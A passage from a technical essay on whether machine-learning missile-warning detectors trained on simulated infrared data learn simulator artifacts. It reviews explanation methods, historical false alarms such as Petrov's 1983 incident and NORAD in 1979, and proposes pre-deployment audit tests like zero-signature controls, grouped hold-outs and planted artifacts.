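None of these experiments used a point-source target, and there are good reasons to expect worse results with one. A heat map can correctly centre on the few pixels that contain the missile even if the network is using the wrong property of those pixels, such as noise that is too steady. Clark and colleagues' results also suggest that some methods would highlight a bright point against a dark background regardless of what the network had learned.

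In the earlier two-cue example, a typical simulated target scores 13 on the combined rule, 4 from the signature and 9 from the artifact. If both cues are in the same pixels, a Shapley calculation based on regions assigns all 13 points to those pixels. It would also assign the full score to those pixels for a detector that uses only the signature. To separate the cues, a developer would have to calculate Shapley values for brightness, steadiness and spot shape instead of regions, which requires suspecting steadiness in advance.

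Grad-CAM also has difficulty with small targets. A common type of network reduces an image 224 pixels wide to a 7 by 7 grid, in which each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. A nine-pixel target fills less than 1 per cent of one cell, so the map cannot distinguish the target from the edge that injection leaves around it. Networks designed for small targets keep finer grids, which reduces this problem.

A method designed for time series can also miss timing cues. Suppose a detector measures steadiness by how far each frame's brightness is from the clip's average. Brightening one frame slightly raises the detector's output if that frame is above the average and lowers it if the frame is below. These effects cancel out when averaged over thousands of clips. Ibarra and colleagues' method averages in this way, so it should find a spike at a fixed moment but miss a target whose brightness fluctuates too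 little throughout the clip.

In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) propose a partial solution for detecting shortcuts that are spread out or invisible. They train one network to predict the suspected attribute (for example, a patient's sex when the task is to detect disease) and another to do the task on data where the attribute is balanced. They then rank the image regions by their importance to each of these networks and to the suspect network. If the suspect network's ranking is more similar to the attribute predictor's than the balanced network's ranking is, the suspect network may be using the attribute. On photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans, the measure varied with how strongly the attribute correlated with the label. The method still requires labels for the attribute. Because it compares regions, it would work better for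 a reused cloud background than for two properties of the same pixel.

### From a heat map to a controlled test

Defenders of explanation methods can reply that a heat map only has to suggest an experiment, not prove anything. Several studies have used explanations successfully this way. After finding that clutter received a large share of the credit for the networks' predictions, Li and colleagues suspected that the networks were using the brightness of the ground. They rescaled it so that the contrast between target and clutter no longer identified the vehicle. Clutter's share fell, which confirmed that brightness was one of the cues. Networks with many parameters still used the clutter, apparently because its texture was unchanged.

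Mital and colleagues also began with a map of which patches the detector relied on when they repaired the glossy simulated SUV. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced known false cues in seven categories of photograph to particular internal features, then switched those features off. The network then relied less on the cues and lost little overall accuracy.

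The reply is partly convincing, but *RoentMod* (2025), which tests chest X-ray models by editing the images, points out that experts have to review large sets of heat maps by hand to find a shortcut. Missile clips would be harder to review than X-rays, since an expert has no intuition about which of nine pixels ought to matter.

Explanations are most useful to a developer when they highlight something other than the missile. If a heatmap highlights a coastline, or the first frame of every clip, the developer can move the coastline or change the ignition time and see whether the detector's score changes. A heatmap that highlights the missile doesn't rule out a shortcut, so the developer would still need to vary the target's noise and blur.

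## The operational record: real launches and false alarms

A missile-warning system in service processes real scenes constantly and real launches occasionally. If it relied on a simulator artifact, errors should eventually appear during operation. How soon depends on whether the artifact causes false alarms or missed launches.

### The sensor launched in 2022

The most direct public statement about moving from simulated to real data concerns the wide-field-of-view sensor launched in 2022. Developers built and tuned its data-processing software on ASSET images. According to Space Systems Command, the software needed "only minimal adjustments" once real data arrived, which brought the processing forward by more than six months.

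This is evidence that ASSET's images resembled the sensor's output fairly closely. If the noise or the backgrounds had been badly wrong, the developers would probably have had to rebuild much of the software. The case also goes further than ASSET's 2017 validation, which used a weather satellite and laboratory cameras, because this sensor was in orbit and doing the job ASSET was meant to simulate.

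The statement comes from a notice about an award the ASSET team won in December 2025. The command that published the notice is ASSET's main backer. The statement gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. It also doesn't specify whether any of the software was a trained classifier, which matters because a hand-written rule uses only the cues its author chose. Nor does it cover performance during an attack, with many missiles in flight at once and an enemy trying to confuse the sensor.

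"Minimal" describes how much work the adjustments took, but a small adjustment can have a large effect. In the earlier two-cue example, lowering one threshold more than doubled the share of real targets that the combined rule detected and more than quadrupled its false alarms. The first adjustments also probably addressed false alarms more than misses, because a new sensor records harmless scenes continuously. Developers can therefore see within days whether the software raises too many alarms, but they have to wait for launches to find out whether it misses them.

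### Three hundred launches without a miss

Suppose a detector misses each launch independently with probability p. The chance of no misses in n launches is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound, the highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect record at least one time in twenty. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n.

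| Launches with no miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single miss in 300 launches would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

By this arithmetic, real launches quickly expose a severe shortcut. The combined rule in the two-cue example detects only 24.4 per cent of real targets, so it has a 1.5 per cent chance of detecting three launches in a row. The version with a much clearer signature detects 97.8 per cent and could easily detect ten in a row, but it would almost certainly miss at least one of 300 launches.

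Iran fired about 320 ballistic missiles at Israel in two attacks in 2024. About 120 were fired in April, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Iran to Golden Dome*, and 200 in October, according to the magazine's *‘Even Better’*. DSP satellites and their successors, the Space-Based Infrared System, gave US and Israeli forces warning of both attacks, according to the magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System*. Satellites can give warning of an attack without detecting every missile in it, so these reports don't establish that the miss rate is below 1 per cent.

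That conclusion requires a count of misses, which these accounts don't include. Lieutenant General Douglas Schiess, quoted in the U.S. Space Force's *Space Force and Air Force Leaders Discuss Missile Defense Strategy*, said that in April the system provided the needed warning but "wasn't good enough" because of delays. An unnamed major told Air & Space Forces Magazine that there was "a far better data fidelity rate" in October, but gave no figure.

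Operators also upgraded software and training between April and October, so the two attacks tested somewhat different systems. The FORGE software that SciTec described as using machine learning came later. Albon reported that the Space Force is preparing to field a new warning architecture. Each new type of sensor begins with no record of real launches. The 2026 war with Iran has presumably given the newer software many more launches, but outsiders could use them as evidence only if the Space Force published the misses along with the detections.

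The launches were also not independent. Each barrage flew on one night, from one country, under much the same weather. If misses depend mainly on conditions that a whole barrage shares, such as cloud over the launch area, the two attacks are closer to two trials than to 320. Two trials without a failure give an upper bound of 78 per cent on the miss rate. The right upper bound is somewhere between 1 and 78 per cent, and finding it would require the individual detection records.

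Even a properly calculated bound applies only to the kinds of launches that were counted. A speaker in Air & Space Forces Magazine described Iran's missiles as "mostly the legacy systems". Satellites have recorded the signatures of older missiles most often, so developers depend least on simulation for them. A detector could find every one of these older missiles and still miss a hypersonic weapon whose signature it had learned only from simulated clips.

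A more basic difficulty is that a missed launch can be counted only if someone learns of it another way. In a barrage against a defended country, radars and impacts provide a separate count. If infrared software missed a faint test launch from a remote site and no other sensor caught it, the miss would not appear in the record.

### One false alarm in 116 days

False alarms are easier to count, and a sensor has many chances to produce one. Forden, Podvig and Postol explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that DSP satellites swept the Earth once every 10 seconds. If each sweep is one frame, a sensor produces 8,640 frames a day. A false-alarm rate of one in a million per frame gives one false alarm every 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. Five such satellites would together average one every 23 days. Keeping a single sensor to one false alarm per decade would require a rate of about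 one in 32 million frames.

Whether one false alarm every 116 days is too many depends on how staff handle it. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported figures for 1979 to the US Senate. The warning system compared each infrared detection with signatures recorded from earlier Soviet launches, which other physical phenomena sometimes resembled. That year duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences about events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous launches. They held another 78, about one every five days, to assess detections that might have threatened North America. Hart and Goldwater counted only four conferences at the next level, "threat assessment", in 1979 and 1980. The staff could evidently handle far more than three false alarms a year, provided that most were easy to dismiss.

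The 3/n rule also applies to frames. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its false-alarm rate is below one in a million, a sensor would need about three million frames without a false alarm, which takes 347 days. But consecutive frames show nearly the same clouds and ground, so three million of them contain much less information than three million separate scenes. Some conditions also occur only once a year.

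### Sunlight over Montana

One such condition probably caused the best-known false alarm in missile warning. The Soviet Union formally accepted its first early-warning satellite system for service in December 1982. On the night of 26 September 1983, during the system's first September in formal service, its software reported a missile launch from the United States, then several more within minutes.

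According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. They then looked for the launches in the satellite's live image and could not confirm them. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, reported the alarm as false. A military commission reportedly found later that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting.

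Forden and colleagues worked out that, at the moment of the alarm, a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, a major missile field, would have continued to the sun. They suggest that high clouds above the base reflected sunlight straight into the sensor, and that the count rose to five launches as different clouds caught the light. They call this a guess, but it fits the commission's reported finding. The Soviet Union also apparently assigned a second satellite the following year to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle, which is consistent with this explanation.

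The designers had tried to avoid this problem by placing the satellites so that they viewed the missile fields at a grazing angle. Rising missiles would then appear against the blackness of space, and reflected sunlight would be weakened by its long path through the air. The arrangement failed near an equinox, when sunlight reflected off clouds that were above most of that air.

The software used no neural network, and it failed on a real background that its designers had not allowed for. That fault resembles missing variation rather than a simulator artifact. A trained classifier would have the same weakness if its simulator never produced that background. For example, the fractal cloud model that researchers proposed for ASSET in 2024 treats cloud surfaces as matte, so it could not generate the mirror-like reflection that Forden and colleagues describe. A classifier trained on those clouds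 would have no examples from which to learn to reject that reflection.

Historians disagree about how dangerous the night was. Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, write that Soviet retaliation would have been "almost certain" if Petrov had passed on the warning. Podvig considers the danger "somewhat exaggerated", arguing that the alarm had probably already gone up the chain automatically, as others did with some regularity, and that Soviet leaders would at most have sent a preliminary command, which made a launch order possible but did not give one. Podvig's version is better supported, though it too relies largely on memoirs and interviews because almost no Soviet documents are available.

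### A simulated attack on NORAD's screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a mass missile attack on North America. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the cause in a memorandum to President Carter, which a White House aide forwarded with a covering note, *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). A test scenario had entered the live warning display, and the staff could not immediately tell that it was false.

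A historical note from the U.S. Space Force describes the test as a simulation of World War III, meant to run on an off-line backup system. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, and Forden and colleagues repeat a version of that story. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the story a distortion. Software that simulated an attack was testing NORAD's computers, and its output somehow moved to the regular display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure.

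According to Brown, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed anomalies within a minute. The display showed more than 200 missiles from submarines, but the radars and DSP satellites were working normally and had detected none. Officials judged the attack false in under six minutes. By then, ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president.

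Of the known false alarms, this one is the closest to the problem of simulator artifacts, because trained staff briefly mistook simulated data for real data. It shows that a plausible scenario can convince people for a few minutes when they have no reason to expect a simulation. It does not test whether simulated pixels look real, because the staff saw processed reports of launches rather than infrared images.

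A similar incident happened in January 1978, when the commander of a Soviet radar site ran its computer in training mode to impress a visiting official, without telling anyone higher up. The training data showed an attack from China. Podvig writes that the alarm reached the General Staff, and that another command centre then cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles would have landed.

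NORAD responded to the 1979 incident by building a separate site for developing and testing software, according to *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. The separate site was a sensible way to keep test messages off the live display. It would not prevent errors from simulator artifacts learned by a classifier, because those artifacts are stored in the model's parameters, which developers deliberately install in the live system. Other faults continued, and in 1985 GAO found that NORAD's false events "have not stopped".

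### Checks that worked, and a learned error

The checks that ended the 1979 alarm could catch the fault because it arose in NORAD's own computers, downstream of the sensors. Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites and one type of radar also sent their data directly to the other command posts, so officers there could compare it with NORAD's version.

The same comparison helped in June 1980, when a faulty circuit at NORAD put random 2s into the missile counts it sent out. Officers saw that the direct data showed no missiles, that different command posts were receiving different numbers, and that the numbers followed no sensible pattern.

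An error by a trained classifier could pass all these comparisons. If the classifier processes the satellite data before they reach the command posts, every post receives the same mistaken report. The error would also look like an ordinary launch, because the classifier has learned to pick out things that resemble the launches in its training data.

Checking infrared alerts against radar is more promising, but it takes time. According to Hart and Goldwater, the radars would detect intercontinental missiles several minutes after the satellites did. Radar may also be unavailable when a false alarm would do the most harm. In *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to ‘evolve’*, Novelly (2026) reported a US general's statement that key radars had been hit during the war. And if the classifier misses a launch, there is no infrared alert to check, so warning has to wait until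 a radar detects the missile.

A second infrared satellite is less likely to catch a false alarm caused by a learned error than one caused by sunlight. Sunlight reflected into one satellite's sensor usually misses a satellite at a different angle, but two classifiers trained on the same simulator may both react to the same harmless pattern. Suppose each classifier processes a frame every ten seconds and has a false-alarm rate of one in a million per frame. If their errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm in the same frame about once in 317,000 years. If a tenth of their false alarms have a trigger that affects both at once, this will happen about once in three years.

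Petrov's crew could also check the satellite picture, which helps when a launch is bright enough to see. Developers want learned detectors partly for targets that are too faint for this check, and Sinn noted that a person could not see some of the simulated targets in a single frame. For such a target, an officer would expect the picture to look empty whether the launch was real or the alarm was false.

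That leaves human judgment about the situation. Petrov thought the United States would not start a war with five missiles, and he knew the new system was still unproven. Podvig argues that the poor reliability of Soviet warning systems was a kind of protection, because operators expected malfunctions. Operators would have less reason to doubt a classifier that had worked well for years, even if its good record came entirely from familiar launches.

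Nazir and Imtiaz add that Petrov could override the computer because he understood how it might fail, and that an official given a 94 per cent probability by an opaque model would be in a harder position. bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence* goes further, claiming that staff would have no choice but to believe the machine. This claim is too strong for any system that still has working radars and people assigned to compare them. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a 2023 study for the US State Department by McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, lists flawed training data, misplaced trust and shorter decision times among the ways AI could raise nuclear risk, but also suggests that AI could give leaders more time to decide. None of these arguments about how officers would behave is based on a measurement of how often officers catch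 a classifier's mistakes.

### Fused warnings in China

The radar check also depends on people knowing which sensor detected what. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, a 2026 analysis of Chinese technical and military writing, Richter and Tom argue that China may be giving this up. China has both infrared satellites and large warning radars, so it could require each to confirm the other, but Richter and Tom think it probably doesn't. Chinese researchers, several of them connected with the military, have instead worked on combining data from many sensors into a single assessment, often with machine learning. Some expect AI to separate real alarms from false ones without slowing the response.

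Richter and Tom acknowledge that combining sensors reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps the system working if one fails. But a wrong reading from one sensor, given with high confidence, can outweigh a correct reading from another. Suppose a launch and a false alarm seem equally likely at first. An infrared classifier, responding to an artifact, then reports odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a launch, while the radar's failure to find anything counts 10 to 1 against. A system that multiplies the two reports odds of 100 to 1 in favour, or a probability of 99 per cent. An officer who saw only that figure would not know that the radar had found nothing.

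The evidence about China is indirect. Richter and Tom, both students at the University of California, Berkeley, worked from published writing, and they say secrecy makes it hard to be confident either way. Published research on sensor fusion also may not reflect what a military has installed. Richter and Tom list some signs that would suggest a real cross-check, including separate AI assessments for each type of sensor and a fused result that is only advisory, and they found few of them in the Chinese literature.

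## Tests for artifact reliance before deployment

Real launches are too rare, and detection records too secret, for developers to wait for operations to reveal that a detector relies on simulator artifacts. They could use six tests to check for this before deployment. Only the last needs real launches, although some of the others need real recordings of empty scenes, which a satellite in orbit collects all day. With synthetic data, the developer controls the whole scene and can change one thing at a time to see how the detector responds. Hofmeijer and colleagues call synthetic data used this way a "probe". Nobody appears to have published results from running all six tests, and the evidence for the individual tests comes almost entirely from other fields.

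### Telling simulated backgrounds from real ones

The developer can start the audit by training a separate classifier to tell real backgrounds from simulated ones, using frames with no missile in them, half real and half simulated. The test frames must come from recordings and simulator runs that the classifier did not train on. With 1,000 test frames, half of each kind, guessing scores 50 per cent on average, with a standard error of 1.6 points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000). A score of 55 per cent is more than three standard errors above that, so it is statistically significant. This calculation assumes that the frames are independent. Consecutive frames of the same clouds are nearly identical, so the standard error would be larger for them.

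Both sets of frames also have to go through the same processing, or the classifier may detect only a difference in file handling. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) took this precaution when testing whether a model's features revealed which of three collections a breast X-ray came from. Every image went through the same brightness handling, cropping and alignment, and only the labels differed from the original task.

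A classifier trained to tell simulated missile data from real data will probably succeed. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) describes tests that identify which data set a sample came from as a widely adopted tool for measuring bias in data sets. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy at identifying which of four public collections a chest X-ray came from, where guessing gives 25 per cent. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), a simple linear classifier separated simulated users from real ones with 90.9 to 99.6 per cent accuracy, depending on the simulator.

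All four chest X-ray collections were real, so a high score does not even prove that simulation is the cause. Training the same classifier to separate two sets of real frames, such as January's and July's, gives a useful comparison. The score is also more useful for comparing two versions of a simulator than for passing or failing one.

Even a perfect classifier score shows only that a cue exists, not that the missile detector uses it. *Validation of Simulation-Based Testing* (2021) tests a model's behaviour more directly by training the classifier on the model's outputs instead of its input images. For missile warning, this would mean comparing the detector's scores on real and simulated empty frames. If the classifier cannot separate the two sets of scores, the difference in the images probably has little effect on how the detector handles empty scenes, though it could still affect how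 it handles launches.

Before training any detector, a developer can also check which cues predict the label well enough to become shortcuts. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this for encrypted internet traffic in *Bias in the Shadows*. They ranked every field in the data by how much it revealed about the label, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (everything), and then considered whether each high-ranking field had any legitimate connection with the label.

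A missile developer could rank simulator settings and simple pixel statistics in the same way. Suppose there are equal numbers of launch clips and other clips, and the sky is clear in 90 per cent of the launch clips but only 50 per cent of the others. Clear sky would then score about 0.15, which is high for something that should have nothing to do with whether a missile is present.

A model can combine fields that are useless separately, so shortcuts may not appear near the top of the ranking. Wang, Xie and colleagues argue that they should, because any field a model exploits must depend on the label, but this claim is too strong. Suppose launches always occur over land by day or over sea at night, and harmless clips show only sea by day or land at night. Neither time nor terrain predicts the label by itself, but together they determine it. The ranking would have to include pairs of settings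 to catch this shortcut.

### The zero-signature control

In a zero-signature control, the developer runs real frames with no missile through the whole injection process with the target's brightness set to zero. The process may resample each frame, change its number format or save it again, but it adds no light. The detector scores every frame before and after this processing. More alarms afterwards would suggest that the detector is reacting to artifacts of the injection process, because no missile signature was added.

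Here is an invented example with 2,000 frames, each from a different hour:

| | Alarm after injection | No alarm after injection |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm before injection** | 12 | 6 |
| **No alarm before injection** | 30 | 1,952 |

The alarm rate rises from 0.9 per cent (18 frames) to 2.1 per cent (42 frames). Because each frame serves as its own comparison, we can use McNemar's test, which counts only the 36 frames whose result changed. If the injection process had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and about 18 of the 36 would be new alarms, with a standard deviation of 3. The actual number is 30, four standard deviations higher. An exact calculation gives a probability of about 7 in 100,000 for a split at least this uneven. Treating the two sets of frames as unrelated would have given a weaker result, about 3.1 standard errors.

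A test would need far fewer frames to detect a strong artifact. In the earlier two-cue example, the combined rule's false-alarm rate would rise from 3.6 to 75.6 per cent if the injection process left the artifact at every brightness.

*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) reports the closest published experiment. It studied detectors meant to recognise photographs in which a program has replaced one area with generated content. Many such programs compress and then rebuild the whole photograph, which slightly alters every pixel, including those outside the edited area.

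The team compressed and rebuilt real photographs without editing them. One detector flagged 91 per cent of these as fake, compared with 1 per cent of the untouched originals. The team then took edited photographs, kept the generated content and restored the original pixels everywhere else. The same detector flagged 11 per cent of these, down from 89 per cent before the restoration. The accuracy of two commercial detection services fell from over 90 per cent to about 55 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

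This is strong evidence that the control can reveal when a model relies on a processing trace. The effect could be much smaller in missile data, because an injection program does not have to rebuild the whole frame.

The zero-brightness control misses any artifact that grows with the target's brightness. For example, a target that fluctuates too little or a spot cut off at the edge of its stamp disappears at zero brightness. If the program only adds the target's light to a stored frame, the frame is unchanged and the detector passes automatically.

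Repeating the control with an extremely faint target closes part of this gap. Over 200 frames, a target with an SNR of 0.01 in one pixel has a combined SNR of 0.14. An ideal detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would flag about 1.4 per cent of such targets. If a detector flags far more, that would suggest it is responding to something other than the target's light, such as a change in how the program rounds pixel values.

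If a detector fails the control, the developer can put every clip that contains no launch through the same process, so that the trace no longer indicates the label. Disguising the trace is less reliable. When Nebioglu and colleagues removed the noise from edited photographs and added new noise with matching statistics, one detector's accuracy fell only from 94.2 to 83.3 per cent. Restoring the original pixels lowered it to 55.4 per cent.

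### Injecting the same signature by two methods

To find artifacts that appear only when a target is present, the developer can use two independently written programs to inject the same target into the same background, with the same flight path and brightness over time. One program might add the target's electrons, with their own shot noise, to a recorded frame. The other might blend in a small patch cut from a simulated clip. The developer then runs the detector on both versions and uses McNemar's test again to check whether any difference in detections is significant.

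A large difference means that the detector responds to the method used to insert the target into the frame. It does not show which method is at fault, and the cause may be as simple as one program adding less light, so the developer should first check that the total brightness matches. Some simulators also give different results when run twice with the same settings, which *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) warns can complicate measurements of this kind. Running each method twice shows how much of the difference is due to chance.

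The test cannot reveal a trace that both methods leave, and methods from different papers can share the same steps. *Ivan-ISTD* (2025) and *Rethinking Generalizable Infrared Small Target Detection* both describe ways to insert small infrared targets into new backgrounds. Both methods look for places where the background resembles the target's original surroundings, then use Poisson blending, which adjusts a pasted patch so that its edges match the new background. Checking one method against the other would not expose a trace of the blending or a tendency to put targets only in certain kinds of place.

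*Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) passed the same real photographs through a compress-and-rebuild network and through a network that enlarges images, then trained a separate detector on the output of each. The compress-and-rebuild network reproduced the photographs more faithfully by most measures but distorted local edges. The enlarging network kept more natural edges but left stronger block patterns. A developer would want methods of injecting artifacts that differ at least this much.

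Camus and colleagues followed a similar principle when they compared the simulators MOCEM and Salsa, although both sets of images passed through the same radar sensor model.

### Holding out whole sources

Developers commonly set aside a random share of clips for testing. In a grouped hold-out, they set aside every clip from one source, such as a simulator, a scenario author, or a range of launch geometries (the angles from which the satellite sees the missile climb). They train the model on the rest, test it on the held-out source, and repeat this for each source. If the model scores far lower than it does with a random split, it may be relying on artifacts of the sources it was trained on.

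An average score can hide a detector's reliance on artifacts. Suppose five people wrote the scenarios, and the detector scores 91, 89, 90, 92 and 61 per cent when each author's clips are held out in turn. The average is 84.6 per cent, but the 61 deserves investigation. That author may have been the only one who didn't start every launch at the same point in the clip. The sample size for this test is five, the number of authors, even if each one made thousands of clips.

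Shaya never divided radar images into training and test sets at random, because images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical. The test on new scenes described earlier was a grouped hold-out, in which accuracy fell from 96.8 to 22.8 per cent. Shaya also held out viewing angles while keeping the number of training images fixed. Networks trained at one angle scored 83 to 89 per cent on other images at that angle. Across all combinations tried, average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees.

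These results suggest that a developer should hold out a continuous block of launch geometries and report how far each test geometry is from the nearest one in training. Holding out every tenth angle would be a very easy test because each held-out angle would be close to angles in training.

There is less evidence on holding out a whole simulator. The closest equivalent again comes from Nebioglu and colleagues. Their best detector trained on a mixture of ordinary and restored edits scored 69.4 per cent on images from editing programs it had trained on and 58.6 per cent on images from one it had not.

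A new test set can also introduce artifacts of its own. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) made a harder test by adding to each image up to seven copies of its real targets, with 75 per cent of the copies placed near the originals. A detector that expected targets to come in groups would have an advantage on this test. If the training scenarios also grouped targets, the detector could learn that shortcut and score higher because of it.

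Grouped hold-outs cannot reveal reliance on an artifact that all the sources share, such as the same standard atmosphere. Accuracy may also drop because the training data lacks variation, rather than because the model relies on an artifact. To tell which, the developer can change only the suspected convention in the held-out clips to match the training clips and check whether accuracy recovers.

### Planting a known artifact

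A clean audit is reassuring only if the audit could have found a problem. To check this, someone outside the audit team makes several copies of the training set and plants a known artifact, such as a slightly cut-off spot or a target that is a little too steady, in the launch clips of some copies. The developer trains a detector on each copy, and the auditors test all the detectors without knowing which ones were trained on the artifact.

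A detector may not use a planted artifact, so the person who planted it has to remove it from some test clips and confirm that detection falls. If the auditors miss a detector that clearly relies on the artifact, their clean results for other detectors are weak evidence. Planting the same artifact at several strengths would show the weakest version they can find. Detectors trained on the unaltered copies show how often the audit raises false alarms, although an alarm on one of those could reflect a real artifact that nobody planted.

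Adebayo and Ibarra and their colleagues used planted shortcuts to calibrate explanation methods in this way. Results from Nebioglu and colleagues provide a similar calibration for a test that removes a processing trace. A network they trained on ordinary edited photographs scored 95.2 per cent on such photographs and 56.7 per cent when the original pixels outside the edit were restored. The same type of network trained on restored photographs scored about 67 per cent on both kinds. Removing the trace therefore distinguished the network that relied on it from the one that did not.

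Calibration measures only how well auditors find the kinds of artifact that were planted. If they find all ten planted artifacts, their miss rate for those kinds could still be as high as 26 per cent, by the 95 per cent upper bound used earlier for launches. The result puts no limit on their miss rate for other kinds.

### Keeping real launches for the end

The last test uses recordings of real launches that the developers have not used for training, choosing between versions, or setting the alarm threshold. Developers should hold out whole missile types or campaigns, since two missiles from one barrage may share the same weather and background. They should also use the recordings only once, because if they fix the detector after seeing which launches it missed, those launches become validation data.

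A detector trained in simulation may need to be calibrated with some real launches before this test. In *Open Set Recognition of Aircraft in Aerial Imagery using Synthetic Template Models*, Bapst, Tran and colleagues (2017) trained programs to recognise C-130 transport aircraft from altered versions of one computer-drawn image. The programs could separate real C-130s from other aircraft and empty background, but calibrating them still required some knowledge of how real C-130s scored.

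Developers have few recorded missile launches and must divide them between setting the detection threshold and testing the model. With 60 launches, a developer might use 20 to set the threshold and keep 40 for testing. If the model detected all 40, its miss rate would be at most 7.2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Testing on all 60 without a miss would lower that limit to 4.9 per cent. Both limits assume that the launches are independent.

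No public study has tested a missile detector trained in simulation this way. Chan came closest in 2001 by testing a network on a second missile flight, but that network had been trained on real measurements.

### Errors in the plume model

The injection tests can't detect an error in the plume model. The zero-signature control removes the plume, and the comparison of two injection methods uses the same incorrect plume in both versions.

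In the earlier two-cue example, the signature-only rule detects 84.1 per cent of simulated targets, whose signature averages 2. If real plumes averaged only 1, the rule's threshold, it would detect half of them. Neither test would reveal this drop, because the rule's false alarms would not change in a zero-signature control and two accurate injection methods would both give a detection rate of 84.1 per cent.

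The table shows which tests could detect four different faults.

| Fault | Zero-signature control | Two injection methods | Grouped hold-outs | Real launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection resamples the whole frame | Yes | If only one method does it | If a held-out simulator does not | Yes |
| Target fluctuates too little | No | If one method adds correct shot noise | If a held-out simulator adds it | Yes |
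| Launch clips reuse a few flight paths | No | No | If whole paths are held out | If real paths differ |
| Plume dims at the wrong altitude | No | No | If a held-out simulator has a better plume model | Yes |

"Yes" means the test could expose the fault if the detector relies on it enough and there are enough clips. A miss on a real launch would not show which fault caused it.

Developers can check the plume model more directly by simulating a launch that a sensor recorded and comparing the two brightness curves. *VisionSIM* (2026) describes a small version of this check. Its simulator reproduced how a mug warmed as it filled with hot tea, and a real thermal camera recorded the same event. Over the next four seconds, the simulated curve differed from the real one on average by 7.6 per cent of the mug's full heating range.

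A plume is hard to model because its brightness depends on combustion, altitude and the air between the plume and the sensor. But one recorded launch provides hundreds of brightness measurements, so this check can reveal a lot from a few launches. It cannot validate the model of a missile that no sensor has recorded.

### Official guidance and access to classified data

American test rules already give independent testers much of the access they would need. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, including missile defence and programmes under special access controls. It requires an independent test set that the developers never see and that shares no examples with the training, validation or ordinary test data. The programme manager must appoint a trusted agent to help maintain the test data and give testers access to the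 training data and the model's technical specifications.

These rules might not catch a simulator artifact, because the manual allows the independent test set to contain real data, synthetic data or both. New clips from the simulator that produced the training data would share no examples with the training set but could still carry the same artifact. The manual requires the test set to represent operational conditions and include unfamiliar examples, and test plans must identify any synthetic data. A careful tester could use those requirements to insist on real frames or a different simulator, but the manual does not explicitly require either.

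The Department of Defense's advisory *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) addresses the problem more directly. It warns that a model trained on synthetic data will work in operation only if those data contain the relevant correlations found in real data, and that developers usually don't know in advance which correlations matter. It also says that omitting features of the real environment is particularly dangerous for machine learning.

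The guidebook recommends checking the data with principal component analysis, which finds the main ways a dataset varies. Very different results for real and synthetic data suggest a flaw in the synthetic data. This check could expose badly simulated clouds, but it would probably miss a trace in nine of a frame's 262,144 pixels. The guidebook also suggests applying explanation methods separately to real and synthetic inputs, which would have the weaknesses of heat maps described earlier.

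Department policy requires programmes to verify, validate and accredit the data behind their models, but in February 2025 the guidebook stated that no official guidance yet explained how. Neither document specifies a zero-signature control, a comparison of injection methods, or a planted artifact.

A cleared government test organisation is the natural choice to run the full audit, with the trusted agent holding the real launch data and planting the artifacts. The zero-signature control, the comparison of injection methods and the final test on real launches only require testers to run chosen clips through the detector. Grouped hold-outs and planted artifacts require retraining it, so the government would need the training data and code, or a contract that obliges the developer to do the retraining. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, on some programmes the government cannot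 even test the model separately from the rest of the system.

Researchers without clearance could still test the method, because public weather-satellite images supply plenty of real missile-free frames and a zero-signature control needs no plume data. Those satellites don't observe the main plume bands, so the results would not apply directly to a warning sensor, but they would show whether common ways of injecting a point-source target leave traces that a detector learns to use.
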